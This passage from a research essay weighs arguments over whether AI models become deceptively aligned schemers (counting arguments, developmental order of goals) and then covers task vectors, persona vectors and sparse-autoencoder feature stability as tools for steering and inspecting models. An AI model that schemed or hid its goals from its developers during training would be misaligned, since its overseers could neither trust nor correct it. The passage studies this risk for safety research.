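Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the related argument that deception is likely because so many different goals could motivate it. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that networks should memorize their training data and fail on everything else. For a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems, almost all the functions that fit those problems get most other sums wrong, yet real networks learn to add. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits, so we can't infer how often it produces deceptive goals from how many are possible. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate place for its goal that could hold almost any goal. They put the chance of deceptive scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps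 0.1 per cent or less.

Hubinger replied in the comments under their essay that a proper count gives simple programs more weight. Memorizing takes a long program, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalize, but deception may take only a short one. Belrose answered that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow a rule about the length of computer programs. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming the essay criticizes, added that counting arguments ignore the path training takes, while other arguments for deception depend on it. The essay therefore mainly answers the low-path-dependence case.

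Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deception requires a model to have goals, care about the long term, understand what its developers want and know that it is in training. The order in which these develop matters. If the model understands what its developers want before it has strong goals of its own, training can direct it towards what they want. Wheaton thinks this order is likely for models that learn from large amounts of text and then learn to follow directions.

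Hubinger also expects a model to learn about the world early, so the main disagreement is over whether, by the time it understands its training, it already has goals that training could extend into the long term. Researchers could test this by examining half-trained models. To apply the answer to a new model, they would also need to know that goals and understanding develop in the same order from run to run.

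### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Some interventions edit a model's weights directly. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_pre

In task arithmetic, a developer adds task vectors to the pretrained weights to combine skills, or subtracts one to remove a skill. This can go wrong because the effects of two changes don't just add up in an ordinary network. Suppose the output is a × b and both weights start at 1. One edit raises a by 0.5 and another raises b by 0.5. Either edit alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, but both together raise it to 2.25, more than the 2 you would get by adding their effects. The straight-line approximation, 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1), gives exactly 2.

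Even if the effects of edits add up exactly, an edit for one task could still change the outputs on another. Steering therefore also needs *weight disentanglement*, in which each edit, or task vector, changes the model's outputs only on inputs for its own task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez et al., 2023) found that linearized models are more disentangled in this sense than ordinary ones.

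Linearizing a model after ordinary fine-tuning makes it less accurate on each task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* reduces this loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the linearized model from the start, which keeps weight disentanglement just as high. The resulting task vectors combined better than those from ordinary fine-tuning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same method, with tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Because fine-tuning a linearized model is essentially the same as training a kernel predictor, as that paper notes, the method is a deliberate form of lazy training.

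Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, use linearized fine-tuning to teach image models a series of tasks without keeping the old data. When they interpolate linearly between the weights of models trained on a first and a second task, they report better results with linearized fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Their full method also adjusts how the weights are averaged and corrects the merged model's features, so its overall performance doesn't show the effect of linearization alone.

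These experiments vary the training regime and test an intervention, but they measure accuracy on images. They still count against the view that richer training always makes a model easier to steer. The models learned useful features in pretraining, and lazy fine-tuning then made further changes easier to combine. If values behaved the same way, a developer could make a model more honest and more cautious with two separate edits and predict their joint effect from the effect of each.

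A task vector is specific to the pretrained model it was computed from. In a model trained from another seed, the same feature may involve different neurons, so adding the vector could change the wrong weights.

### Persona vectors and other steering vectors

Persona vectors are directions in a model's hidden activity that correspond to character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. To find one, they instruct a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract its average activity when avoiding the trait from its average activity when showing it. A developer can track how far the model's activity moves along this direction, or add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it.

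The vector can also be useful during fine-tuning. If training data would make a model more malicious, the developer can add the malice vector during training and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the malice that helps the model fit the data, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

This work measures traits that resemble values, but it doesn't vary the training regime. It supports the case for rich features because developers extract the vector from the model they want to steer. The vector can differ between training runs as long as the same procedure finds it. Reusing an old vector is riskier, since steering vectors transferred poorly between Pythia models trained with different seeds, and misalignment directions varied with the training data.

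Vectors may be easier to reuse between a model and versions trained from it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with versions trained to reason at length before they answer. They found vectors that made a base model use particular reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result, and used activity in the trained model to decide when to apply them. The steered base model recovered about 76 per cent of the gain in maths accuracy for models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11 per cent for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

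Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use behaviours they already had. This fits the small kernel changes that Nguyen and colleagues measured under reinforcement learning. If values work the same way, a developer could find many of the relevant features before reinforcement learning begins. But the steered model still depended on the trained one to determine when to use each behaviour, and a developer can't predict when a behaviour will occur just from knowing that the model is capable of it.

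### Features that depend on the search

To inspect a model, a developer first has to find its features, and the search itself involves random choices. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's internal activity. It learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each pattern of activity from a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.

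An autoencoder has its own seed, separate from the seed of the model it describes. If two autoencoders trained on the same model give different dictionaries, the difference comes from the autoencoders' training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30 per cent of features matched between large autoencoders with different seeds. A developer who found a feature for deception in one of these dictionaries might well not find it in another.

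Small dictionaries can be much more stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 15 features five times on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They paired the features of every two runs and counted a pair as a match when its cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) matched. But 15 features describe only broad kinds of reasoning step, and a dictionary that small could easily leave out a rare goal.

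Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful account of large dictionaries. In their theory, a model's activity is built from a fixed set of basic features, and a larger autoencoder recovers more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text-embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 also appeared in every larger one. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched when the autoencoders were trained on different collections of text.

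These tests varied the training text and the size of the dictionary, not the seed, so they don't contradict the 30 per cent figure. They suggest that a feature found in several dictionaries is more likely to be a real part of the model. But if dictionaries learn common features first, a tendency that a model rarely shows would appear only in a very large dictionary, or in one trained on text that brings it out.

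None of these experiments shows whether models trained from different seeds share features. To find out, someone could train several autoencoders on each model, then compare how often features match between autoencoders trained on the same model and between those trained on different models. If 30 per cent matched in both cases, the autoencoders would account for the disagreement, and the models might well have the same features. If 90 per cent matched within a model but only 30 per cent between models, the models themselves would probably differ. Repeating the test at several values of γ would show whether richer training makes the models' features more alike.
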